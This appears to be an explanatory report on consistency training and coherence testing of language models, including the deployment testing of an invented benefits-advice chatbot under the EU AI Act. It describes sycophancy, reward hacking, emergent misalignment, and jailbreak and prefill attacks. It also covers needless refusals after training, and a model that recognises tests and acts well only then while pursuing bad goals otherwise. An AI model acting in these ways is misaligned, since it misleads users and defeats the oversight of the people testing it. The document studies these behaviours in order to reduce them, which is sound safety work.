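The trained models usually did well on new facts or conversations when the type of check was the same as in training. Results on new types of check were much less predictable, as the failure on negation and the success on transitivity show. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on more types of check when a developer doesn't know which rules will matter, but this leaves fewer types that a tester can hold out to see whether the training generalizes.

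We also don't know how well these training methods work on the strongest models, since the largest model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters. The evidence on size is mixed. The 31-billion-parameter judge kept using all three verdicts, while the 8-billion-parameter one mostly found violations, but the betting penalty was less stable at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Commercial models have room to improve. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna contradicted itself in 40% to 44% of the rule-judging conversations and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 58% to 62%. Most hospitals and courts that use such models can't retrain them freely, so they would have to rely on the developer to retrain them and then test the result themselves.

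## Does training for consistency make a model safer?

Consistency training can also target safety by teaching a model to respond to a prompt in the same way whether or not it contains a misleading cue. This training has made good behaviour more robust in models that behaved well without the cue. It had mixed results in models with deliberately induced faults, reducing some and making others worse.

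Most of the experiments concern four problems. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears across many subjects after training on bad examples in one subject, such as risky financial advice. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse.

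### Copying the response to a clean prompt

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen, and the model correctly advises against it. A second doctor asks the same question but adds "I'm fairly sure it's fine", and the model agrees. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the first answer to correct the second:

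1. The model answers the clean prompt.
2. The developer adds a misleading cue to make a "wrapped" prompt.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give its clean answer to the wrapped prompt.

Nobody has to write the correct answers. The method can only spread behaviour that the model already has.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a variant called activation consistency training (ACT). It compares the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model reads a prompt, instead of its words. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, the training minimises the average of

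$$\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped})-h_{t,l}(\text{clean})\rVert^2$$

The clean activations come from the model before training and stay fixed. The comparison covers only the tokens both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. An earlier test suggested the idea could work. When the researchers overwrote the wrapped activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the clean ones, it resisted users' wrong suggestions 86% of the time instead of 49%.

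Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on five Google models. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, with little effect on accuracy when the user expressed no opinion. BCT was much better than ACT at preventing jailbreaks. On one benchmark, it cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. After BCT, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, averaged over two benchmarks for each measure. After ACT, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. The researchers expect that adding such harmless requests to the training data would reduce the needless refusals.

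The jailbreak training used only examples in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that without this filtering, their methods could train a model to be consistently unsafe. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. For instance, a model that rightly learns to disregard a doctor's hunch that ibuprofen is fine might also disregard a remark that the patient stopped taking warfarin last month, which should change the answer.

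### Other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more things to match between the clean and wrapped prompts. One is the model's attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. The other is the values inside its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Matching either one reduced sycophancy more than BCT did on the main test.

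BCT did better when the problem developed over a whole response or conversation. In a prefill attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how to". BCT reduced the extra compliance from these attacks to zero in both models tested. In another test, a user rejected every answer from Gemma-3-27B, 20 times in total. By the last turn, a judge model rated 62% of the untrained model's replies to everyday requests as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to 0%, while the three methods that match internal states raised it to between 85% and 90%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that those methods had too little to match, because the clean prompt contained only the question and the wrapped one was a long conversation.

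Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. BCT on jailbreaks alone cut a measure of sycophancy by 58%. But the model that BCT had taught to stay calm under rejection became easier to manipulate in one respect. The researchers gave it facts about a figure such as Hitler, then scored its answers from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted human values. Training raised the average score from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after. The model may have learned to cooperate with whatever the user wanted.

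The effect of the same calmness training on jailbreaks is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text reports that the success rate of attacks rose from 49% to 87%, which would mean the training made the model much less safe. An appendix gives the same figures as the rate of *refusals*, which would mean it made the model much safer.

### Models that were faulty to begin with

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied consistency training on models that already misbehave. They fine-tuned copies of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy or a spurious correlation. Models with the spurious correlation learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".

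They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were ACT and BCT. In the other five, the model wrote its own training answers:

| Method | How it produces a training answer |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable |
| Diverse decoding | Generates three answers in different ways and has a ranking model choose |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer only if it agrees with one given in another format |
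| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its first draft |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model score its answer and puts the score in front |

In one run, researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to reward hack, had it answer 500 new prompts using the self-confidence method, and fine-tuned it on those answers. They then measured whether it hacked more or less than before.

The middle columns below show the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last column covers all methods and sizes.

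| Fault | Average rate before | ACT | BCT | Other five methods | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | 25% |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but the runs in their results tables add up to 682. They conclude that consistency training tends to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment and to increase sycophancy. The last column slightly overstates the evidence that sycophancy increases, because it counts every run without a decrease. That includes runs with no change, even if the model was already sycophantic every time and could not get worse.

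ACT and BCT may have had large effects because they damaged the models. After these two methods, the models averaged 28% and 26% on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%. After the other five, they averaged 52% to 53%. The appendix's MMLU tables don't fully agree, but if these scores are right, the damage was severe. The sycophancy test asked whether a model would accept a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. A damaged model might not be able to find the right answer, so it would have no basis for disagreeing. It might also be too impaired to cheat well on other tasks. Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues saw this kind of collapse.

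Consistency training reduced one fault but did not make the models safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani first considered an explanation based on selection. Suppose a method samples $k$ answers to a prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is faulty:

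$$\eta(s)=P(\text{faulty}\mid \text{score}=s)$$

They prove that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and this probability never falls as $k$ increases. If $\eta$ never rises as the score rises, the reverse holds.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. Selecting the highest-scoring of three samples yields a high-scoring answer with probability $\tfrac78$, so the selected answer is sycophantic with probability $\tfrac78\times0.6+\tfrac18\times0.4=0.575$. With more samples, this probability approaches 0.6. If high-scoring and low-scoring answers were equally likely to be sycophantic, selection would not change the rate of sycophancy.

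The data mostly did not fit this explanation. In most cases, the share of faulty answers varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, which is too little to explain the larger changes. Using more samples did not strengthen the effect either. In a reward-hacking test with Llama-3.1-8B, self-rewarding worked best with one sample per prompt, which leaves nothing to select from. It reduced hacking by 22% with one sample and not at all with eight.

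The alternative explanation is a shift in the training distribution. The answers that a method produces can differ in style and content from the model's usual ones, and fine-tuning on them may change the model regardless of which candidates the method picks. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on their single most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. The source of the answers also mattered. Replacing half of them with answers from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled the reduction in reward hacking, but using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction, even though that model is stronger. All this evidence is indirect, and Africa and Mani say that a complete causal account is still missing.

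Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on the single most probable answer lowered it by only 0.7 points on average, while four of the five other methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection contributes to sycophancy, but only self-confidence and diverse decoding choose the highest-scoring of several answers, and diverse decoding slightly reduced sycophancy. Something else in the other methods, such as asking the model to revise its draft, may explain the increases.

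### Why the two sets of results differ

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues but increased it in those by Africa and Mani. Both methods train a model to respond to wrapped prompts as it does to clean ones, and the models in the two studies responded differently to clean prompts before this training. The Google models that Irpan and colleagues used usually answered clean prompts well, so the training extended that behaviour to wrapped prompts. Africa and Mani had made their models sycophantic beforehand, and they argue that the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic already.

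This is a good general account of the risk, but it doesn't fully explain their results. In their example, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor without suggesting an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. The reward-hacking models were also faulty before training, yet they improved.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic answers mostly followed the same template of praise and agreement, while reward-hacking answers varied widely. When two Llama models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. At 70 billion parameters, the five methods that use the model's own answers increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, which may fit this explanation if larger models hack more systematically.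 But ten runs on two versions of one model are weak evidence, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten.

Most deployed chatbots are instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned to follow instructions and match human preferences, and this seems to protect against the increase in sycophancy. With the five methods that use the model's own answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but changed by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average over all five models of up to 20 billion parameters was about 4 points, so the other three must have averaged close to zero, and nearly all of the average increase came from one base model. The comparison excludes ACT and BCT, which had the largest effects, and an average near zero can result from increases in some runs offsetting decreases in others.

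### Agreement across prompts is not logical coherence

Pres and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consistency. Invariance means the answer stays the same when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Equivariance means the answer changes correspondingly when the question changes. ACT and BCT train invariance, but most of the checks in logic and probability, such as the negation check, require equivariance.

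A model can avoid sycophancy without being logically coherent, and vice versa. It could ignore every user's opinion and still claim that a patient takes warfarin but no anticoagulant. Or it could accept whatever a user suggests and reason flawlessly from it, staying coherent within each conversation. Africa and Mani call sycophancy a coherent fault, meaning that the behaviour is stable, not that the answers could all be true. A model that agrees with one user that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, and with another that it is 7, has contradicted itself. Comparing answers given to users with opposite opinions would catch this.

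None of these experiments trained a model on negation, implication or the rules of probability, so they don't show that semantic loss, or a reward for logically consistent answers, would make a model more sycophantic. But any method that takes its targets from the model's own answers, including one that trains for logical consistency, can reinforce errors in those answers. A model whose answers wrongly describe warfarin as harmless in pregnancy could learn to repeat the error in its advice on prescriptions, diet and breastfeeding. Including known facts in the training data would help prevent this. The experiments are also a reason to test for sycophancy and harmful compliance after any consistency training, even if the training covered only logic.

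### Is a coherent model with bad goals more dangerous?

A model that pursues a bad goal coherently could do more harm than one that pursues it incoherently. Suppose a model that helps a hospital with purchasing tends to favour one drug company. If it does this only occasionally and gives conflicting reasons, the damage is limited and staff may notice the contradictions. Training that made its choices and reasons consistent without removing the bias would increase the damage and make the problem harder to detect.

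Pres and colleagues discuss a more serious version of this objection in an appendix to their case for consistency training. A model that must behave consistently across many situations, and describe its behaviour accurately, could do so more efficiently by representing what kind of system it is, how it tends to act and how people treat it than by memorising thousands of separate cases. That self-model could help it recognise when someone is testing it. A model with bad goals could then behave well during tests and pursue those goals at other times.

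Pres and colleagues don't think this is a decisive argument against consistency training. A model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully, they reply, might report a deceptive intention, which would be easier than uncovering it through extensive testing. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the training covers more situations, because the model's words and actions have to agree in all of them. They still recommend testing such models for deception and for awareness of being tested, and they concede that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.

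Their replies are strongest for training that compares what a model says about itself with what it does. ACT, BCT and negation checks don't make this comparison, so a model could pass all three while misdescribing its goals. Even training that makes this comparison covers only behaviour the developer observes. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and describes itself as well behaved, is consistent on everything in the training data.

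There is little direct evidence on whether training for consistency makes a model safer or less safe. Larger models already show fewer obvious cycles in their stated preferences, so the concern does not depend entirely on consistency training. Africa and Mani did not test models that scheme or deceive, but they expect scheming to be a coherent, goal-directed fault. If they are right that consistency training strengthens stable faults, it could strengthen scheming too.

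## Could a coherence test decide whether a model is ready for deployment?

A coherence test can justify keeping a model out of use, because every genuine violation involves at least one error, but a pass does not by itself justify deployment, because a coherent model can still be wrong. How much an organisation learns from the test depends on which system it tests, which cases it picks and what it decides before testing.

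Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to advise its case handlers on disability claims. A handler uploads a claimant's file and asks questions about it, but makes the final decision. In this invented scheme, claimants qualify if a medical condition stops them from doing their usual job, that condition will probably last at least 12 months, and they earn less than $1,500 a month.

### Fixing the system and writing the checks

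The agency has to test the exact system its staff will use. It should record the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the documents and tools the model can reach, and the program that extracts an answer from each reply. The developer's published scores can't replace this test because they come from different questions and prompts, and even an irrelevant remark in a prompt can make a model much less coherent.

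Experts in benefits law then write the checks. For this scheme, they might choose these:

| Check | What the tester does | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Asks about each condition and about eligibility, in separate calls | "Eligible" exactly when the model says the claimant meets all three conditions |
| Negation | Asks if the claimant earns less than $1,500, then if they earn $1,500 or more | Exactly one "yes" |
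| Duration | Asks for the probability that the condition lasts 12 months, then 24 | The second is no higher |
| Added evidence | Adds a second doctor's report that agrees with the first | An eligible claimant stays eligible |
| Irrelevant change | Changes the claimant's name or the order of the documents | Eligibility stays the same |
| Decisive change | Raises an eligible claimant's earnings to $2,000 | "Eligible" becomes "not eligible" |

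A model that called every claimant eligible would pass the checks for added evidence and irrelevant changes but fail the last one. The tester should also count how often the model answers "cannot tell". That answer is right only if the file lacks the information.

At least two experts should judge independently whether each rule has exceptions. For example, if the second doctor agrees with the first but mentions a new treatment that usually works within six months, the claimant may no longer be eligible. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. They note that a tester can also use looser rules and have people examine the results. The agency could do both, counting only violations of the strict rules towards the pass mark and using the looser ones to find other possible errors.

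The test items need checking too. For part of their medical benchmark, Huang and colleagues had 210 items, about a fifth of the total, rechecked by annotators, who agreed with 93.5% of them. That is accurate enough to compare models whose scores differ by tens of percentage points. But if 6.5% of the agency's items were faulty, the agency could not confirm a violation rate below 1% without having an expert review every apparent violation.

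Repeating identical questions will show how much of the incoherence is noise. A contradiction caused by noise still counts against the model, because it can just as easily make a claimant lose the benefit, but it needs a different remedy.

### How many cases are enough?

The agency should draw its test cases at random from recent real claims and use questions that handlers actually asked. It should count failures by claim rather than by answer, so that a claim fails if its answers break any of the checks.

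If the true violation rate is $p$ and the claims are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ claims is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 claims and no violations, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. Even a few violations raise the bound considerably:

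| Violations in 300 claims | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Getting the bound down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims without a single violation.

A small test that tolerates no violations is also unfair to good models. Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It could demand no violations in 300 claims, or allow up to four in 1,000. The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass:

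| True violation rate | Passes with 0 in 300 | Passes with at most 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

The larger test is slightly more likely to fail a model that should fail, and much less likely to fail one that should pass. A model with one violation per 1,000 claims would fail the smaller test by chance about a quarter of the time.

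These figures assume that the test cases are independent. If the agency takes 60 claims and writes five versions of each, it has 300 test cases, but a fault that appears in one version of a claim may appear in all five. In the worst case, the 300 cases provide only as much information as 60 independent ones, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate.

They also depend on the sample being representative, and even then the bound only limits the average violation rate. Suppose 1% of claimants have epilepsy and the model contradicts itself on every one of them. The overall violation rate is 1%, and a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none of these claimants. An agency that handles 100,000 claims a year would then give incoherent advice on 1,000 people with epilepsy, even though the test found no contradictions. And if the sample came from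 a region where the agency had sent all epilepsy claims to a specialist unit, testing more claims from that region would not reveal the problem.

The remedy is to sample each important kind of claim separately. If 59 sampled claims of one kind show no violations, the agency can be 95% confident that the violation rate for that kind is at most 5%. To have the same confidence in the bounds for ten kinds at once, it needs 104 claims of each with no violations, because every additional bound is another chance to be wrong. It can't sample kinds of claim that nobody has thought of, or that a change in the law will create next year.

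### Searching for bad cases

A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare faults, so the agency should also search for them. Testers can combine unusual circumstances by hand or use a genetic algorithm, as Fluri and colleagues did with a chess engine. They ran theirs twice because little theory predicts how well such algorithms work. In the second run, they found a position where the engine's evaluation changed by more than half of its full range, a larger error than any from their random search.

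Searching for violations does not measure the violation rate in real use. If a tester tries 2,000 cases and finds 40 violations, the 2% depends as much on the tester's skill and persistence as on the model. The rate among real claims could be far lower, because the tester picked cases likely to cause violations, or higher, if the tester missed the kinds of cases that cause them. A search that finds no violations is equally hard to interpret.

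If the tester knows how the search departed from random sampling, they can correct for this. For example, if the search picked claimants with two jobs ten times as often as they occur, the tester can count each violation among them as a tenth of a violation. But a genetic algorithm chooses new cases based on what it has already found, so the tester usually has no such correction factor.

The agency can still estimate how often a fault occurs. Suppose the search shows that the model sometimes counts only one salary when a claimant has two jobs. The agency finds from its archive that 2% of claimants have two jobs, and draws a random sample of their claims. If the model contradicts itself on half of the sample, the fault affects about 1% of all claims. Some faults should rule out deployment however rare they are, such as withdrawing eligibility when the file mentions a suicide attempt.

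### Weighting violations by harm

Contradictions differ in what they can do to a claimant, so the agency needs separate limits for serious and minor ones. These numbers are only illustrations:

| Violation | Possible result | Highest acceptable bound |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility conflicts with the model's own findings | A wrongful refusal or a wrongful award | 1% |
| Estimates of how long the condition will last conflict | A review at the wrong time | 5% |
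| Two explanations of the same decision conflict | A confusing letter | 10% |

A single weighted score is simpler but can hide the violations that matter most. If a wrongful refusal counts 20 points and a confusing letter 1 point, a new version of the chatbot that prevents 30 confusing letters but causes one more wrongful refusal would improve its score by 10 points. The agency might reasonably use such a score to choose between versions that both meet the separate limits, but not to replace those limits.

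Until an expert determines which of two conflicting answers is wrong, the agency should assume the more harmful possibility. It also has to decide whether errors in both directions count. Under Huang and colleagues' rules for rating clinical trials, an overall rating is a structural violation only if it is more favourable than the rating for the worst individual area, but their headline score counts any mismatch. Most people would probably consider wrongly refusing a disability claim worse than wrongly awarding one, but this is a value judgement, so claimants as well as officials should have a say in it.

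The agency can set the limits by comparing the model with current practice. It could give variants of the same claim to different case handlers and see how often their decisions conflict. If human handlers conflict on 8% of claims, refusing a model that contradicts itself on 2% might leave claimants worse off. But the comparison understates the model's risk in one way, because a handler's peculiarities affect only that handler's caseload, while a fault in the model affects every similar claimant in the country, possibly for months before anyone sees the pattern.

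### Deciding in advance, and testing again

The agency should write down the checks, sample size, weights and limits before it sees any results. Otherwise somebody can always find a reason not to count a particular violation. It also needs a rule about repeat attempts. A model with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-claim test, but if the supplier may try five times, each on a fresh sample, the chance of passing at least once rises to 22%. Competition between suppliers has the same effect, even if nobody games the test. If 20 suppliers each offer a model with a 1% violation rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The agency can address this by retesting the winner on new claims.

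A separate team, or an outside one, should manage the held-out checks. Once developers have seen the claims the model failed on, those claims can still be used to check that old faults haven't returned, but they no longer measure how often new ones occur.

The agency should repeat the test after every change, including a new model version, an edited prompt, an extra document in the chatbot's library or an amendment to the law. The supplier may also have changed the training without the agency knowing. Africa and Mani point out that developers of models such as Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 have sampled several answers and trained on selected ones, which is a form of consistency training. Because such training can increase sycophancy, they call for careful auditing in critical systems. The agency should therefore also test for sycophancy each time.

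Comparing two versions on the same claims takes less work than testing the new one from scratch. Only the claims that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that among 1,000 claims, the new version fails a check on 14 that the old one passed, and passes on 6 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time. That isn't strong evidence that the new version is worse, but an agency should still read the 14 new contradictions before deciding.

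### A bar, a diagnosis, a restriction or an alarm

A coherence test works best as a veto on deployment. A model that breaks the test's limits is not deployed, and one that meets them goes on to an accuracy test, in which experts decide a random sample of claims and the agency compares the model's answers with theirs. Blocking release is the most demanding use of a coherence test, because the sample, the rules and the limits all have to be defensible.

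The test needs no pass mark when developers use it as a diagnostic, because the pattern of violations helps them locate the problem. If the model gives different answers to a repeated question, asking several times may help. If it answers well about each condition but draws the wrong conclusion about eligibility, a short program can combine the three answers instead.

This suggests a third use, limiting what the model may do. The agency could let the chatbot find dates and earnings in the file, a task on which it rarely contradicts itself, but not answer questions about eligibility. Many organisations will find this more practical than a single yes-or-no decision. The software should enforce the limit by refusing to pass questions such as "So does she qualify?" to the model, because some handlers will ask them if they can.

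The test can also run during everyday use. Each time a handler asks about eligibility, the software sends the model the opposite question in a separate call and refers the claim to a senior colleague if the answers conflict. Suppose the answer shown to the handler is wrong on 800 of 10,000 claims, and the two answers conflict on 600 claims, including 300 of the wrong ones. Reviewing those 600 claims would catch 300 errors, whereas reviewing 600 random claims would catch about 48.

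But 500 errors remain among the 9,400 claims that raised no alarm, so 5.3% of those answers are still wrong. If staff come to treat the absence of an alarm as approval, the outcome could be worse than having no alarm. The reviewer should look at the file first, and then see both answers and the rule they break rather than only a warning. The agency also has to monitor whose claims are delayed. The European Commission's *Essential Services* notes, in its examples for benefits systems, that flagging an application can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. If the model contradicts itself more often about mental illness than about broken bones, people with mental illness will wait longer.

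### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats a chatbot like this one as high-risk. The Commission gives a nearly identical example, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits. The handler remains responsible for the decision, but the answers materially influence it. By contrast, the Commission exempts a chatbot that only supplies facts such as the applicant's age, and software that summarises medical reports, provided that the handler must review the information. Its guidelines on this part of the law were still a draft open for comment in mid-2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. A summary that contradicts the medical report could also deprive a claimant of the benefit, so an agency would be wise to test exempt tools too.

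The Act's testing requirements are similar to the procedure above. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose before it goes on the market or into service. Providers must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article sets no numbers and lets providers choose the metrics.

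Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. In the text the European Commission published as *Article 15* in spring 2026, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout its life, and come with instructions that state its accuracy. It must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". A pair of contradictory answers could well count as an inconsistency, but the article doesn't define the word. The requirement to "perform consistently" means that accuracy and robustness should not deteriorate over time, which a model could achieve while contradicting itself at a steady rate. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance and find shortcomings in the provisions.

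Neither article mentions logical coherence, so neither explicitly requires a coherence test. A provider could include one in its testing under Article 9, and a regulator could ask the provider of an AI legal adviser why it had not done so.

Neither article applies yet. The amendment of 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

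Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the requirements. By then the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists August 2026 as the start of work on the accuracy standard, so providers may have to choose their own metrics for some time.

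A report on testing AI systems by ISO/IEC (2020), two organisations that write standards jointly, has a section on metamorphic testing, the method behind coherence checks. The final draft of a newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), organises testing around risk and includes a worked risk assessment. A further part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* on systems that turn prompts into text, was still in preparation in June 2026. It will cover how to assess the quality and safety of such systems and how to interpret the results, so an agreed coherence test would fit most naturally there.

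In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it and to monitor it afterwards. The category includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions about access to critical government services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 risk framework also recommends testing before deployment and regularly during use. For medical devices, December 2024 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan to make to an AI model and how they will test them. A hospital supplier could include a coherence test in such a plan.

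### The case against a pass mark

Critics can object that a pass mark will encourage developers to train for the test. Secret checks, new claims and an outside tester with no stake in the result make this harder but don't fully solve the problem, so the agency still needs the accuracy test. If it can't afford one, it shouldn't treat a good coherence score as a substitute.

False assurance is probably the greater danger in practice. People soon shorten "no violations in 300 claims" to "passed", and then take "passed" to mean "safe", especially in a purchasing department that never saw the protocol. Publishing the result as a bound with its scope would partly address this, for example "violations in fewer than 1% of ordinary claims from 2026, with 95% confidence; not tested on appeals", though some readers will still ignore the part about appeals. Abandoning the pass mark would not remove the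 danger, because the agency must still decide whether to use the chatbot. An official who approves it after an impressive demonstration has also applied a threshold, but one that nobody else can see or challenge.

The objection about rigid rules is harder to answer. Benefits law leaves room for judgement, and a test made of strict rules rewards a model that applies them mechanically. If a claimant earns $1,510 in one month because of a late payment, a sensible adviser might say that the limit shouldn't decide the case. If a model said the same, the conclusion check would record a violation. The agency can let the model state an exception and have an expert decide whether it is a good one. It can also restrict the strict checks to rules that have no exceptions. But expert review is slow, and if few rules qualify for the strict checks, the test may end up covering arithmetic and dates while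 leaving out the questions on which claimants most often lose. A low violation rate on the remaining checks would not justify letting the model decide those questions instead of a person.
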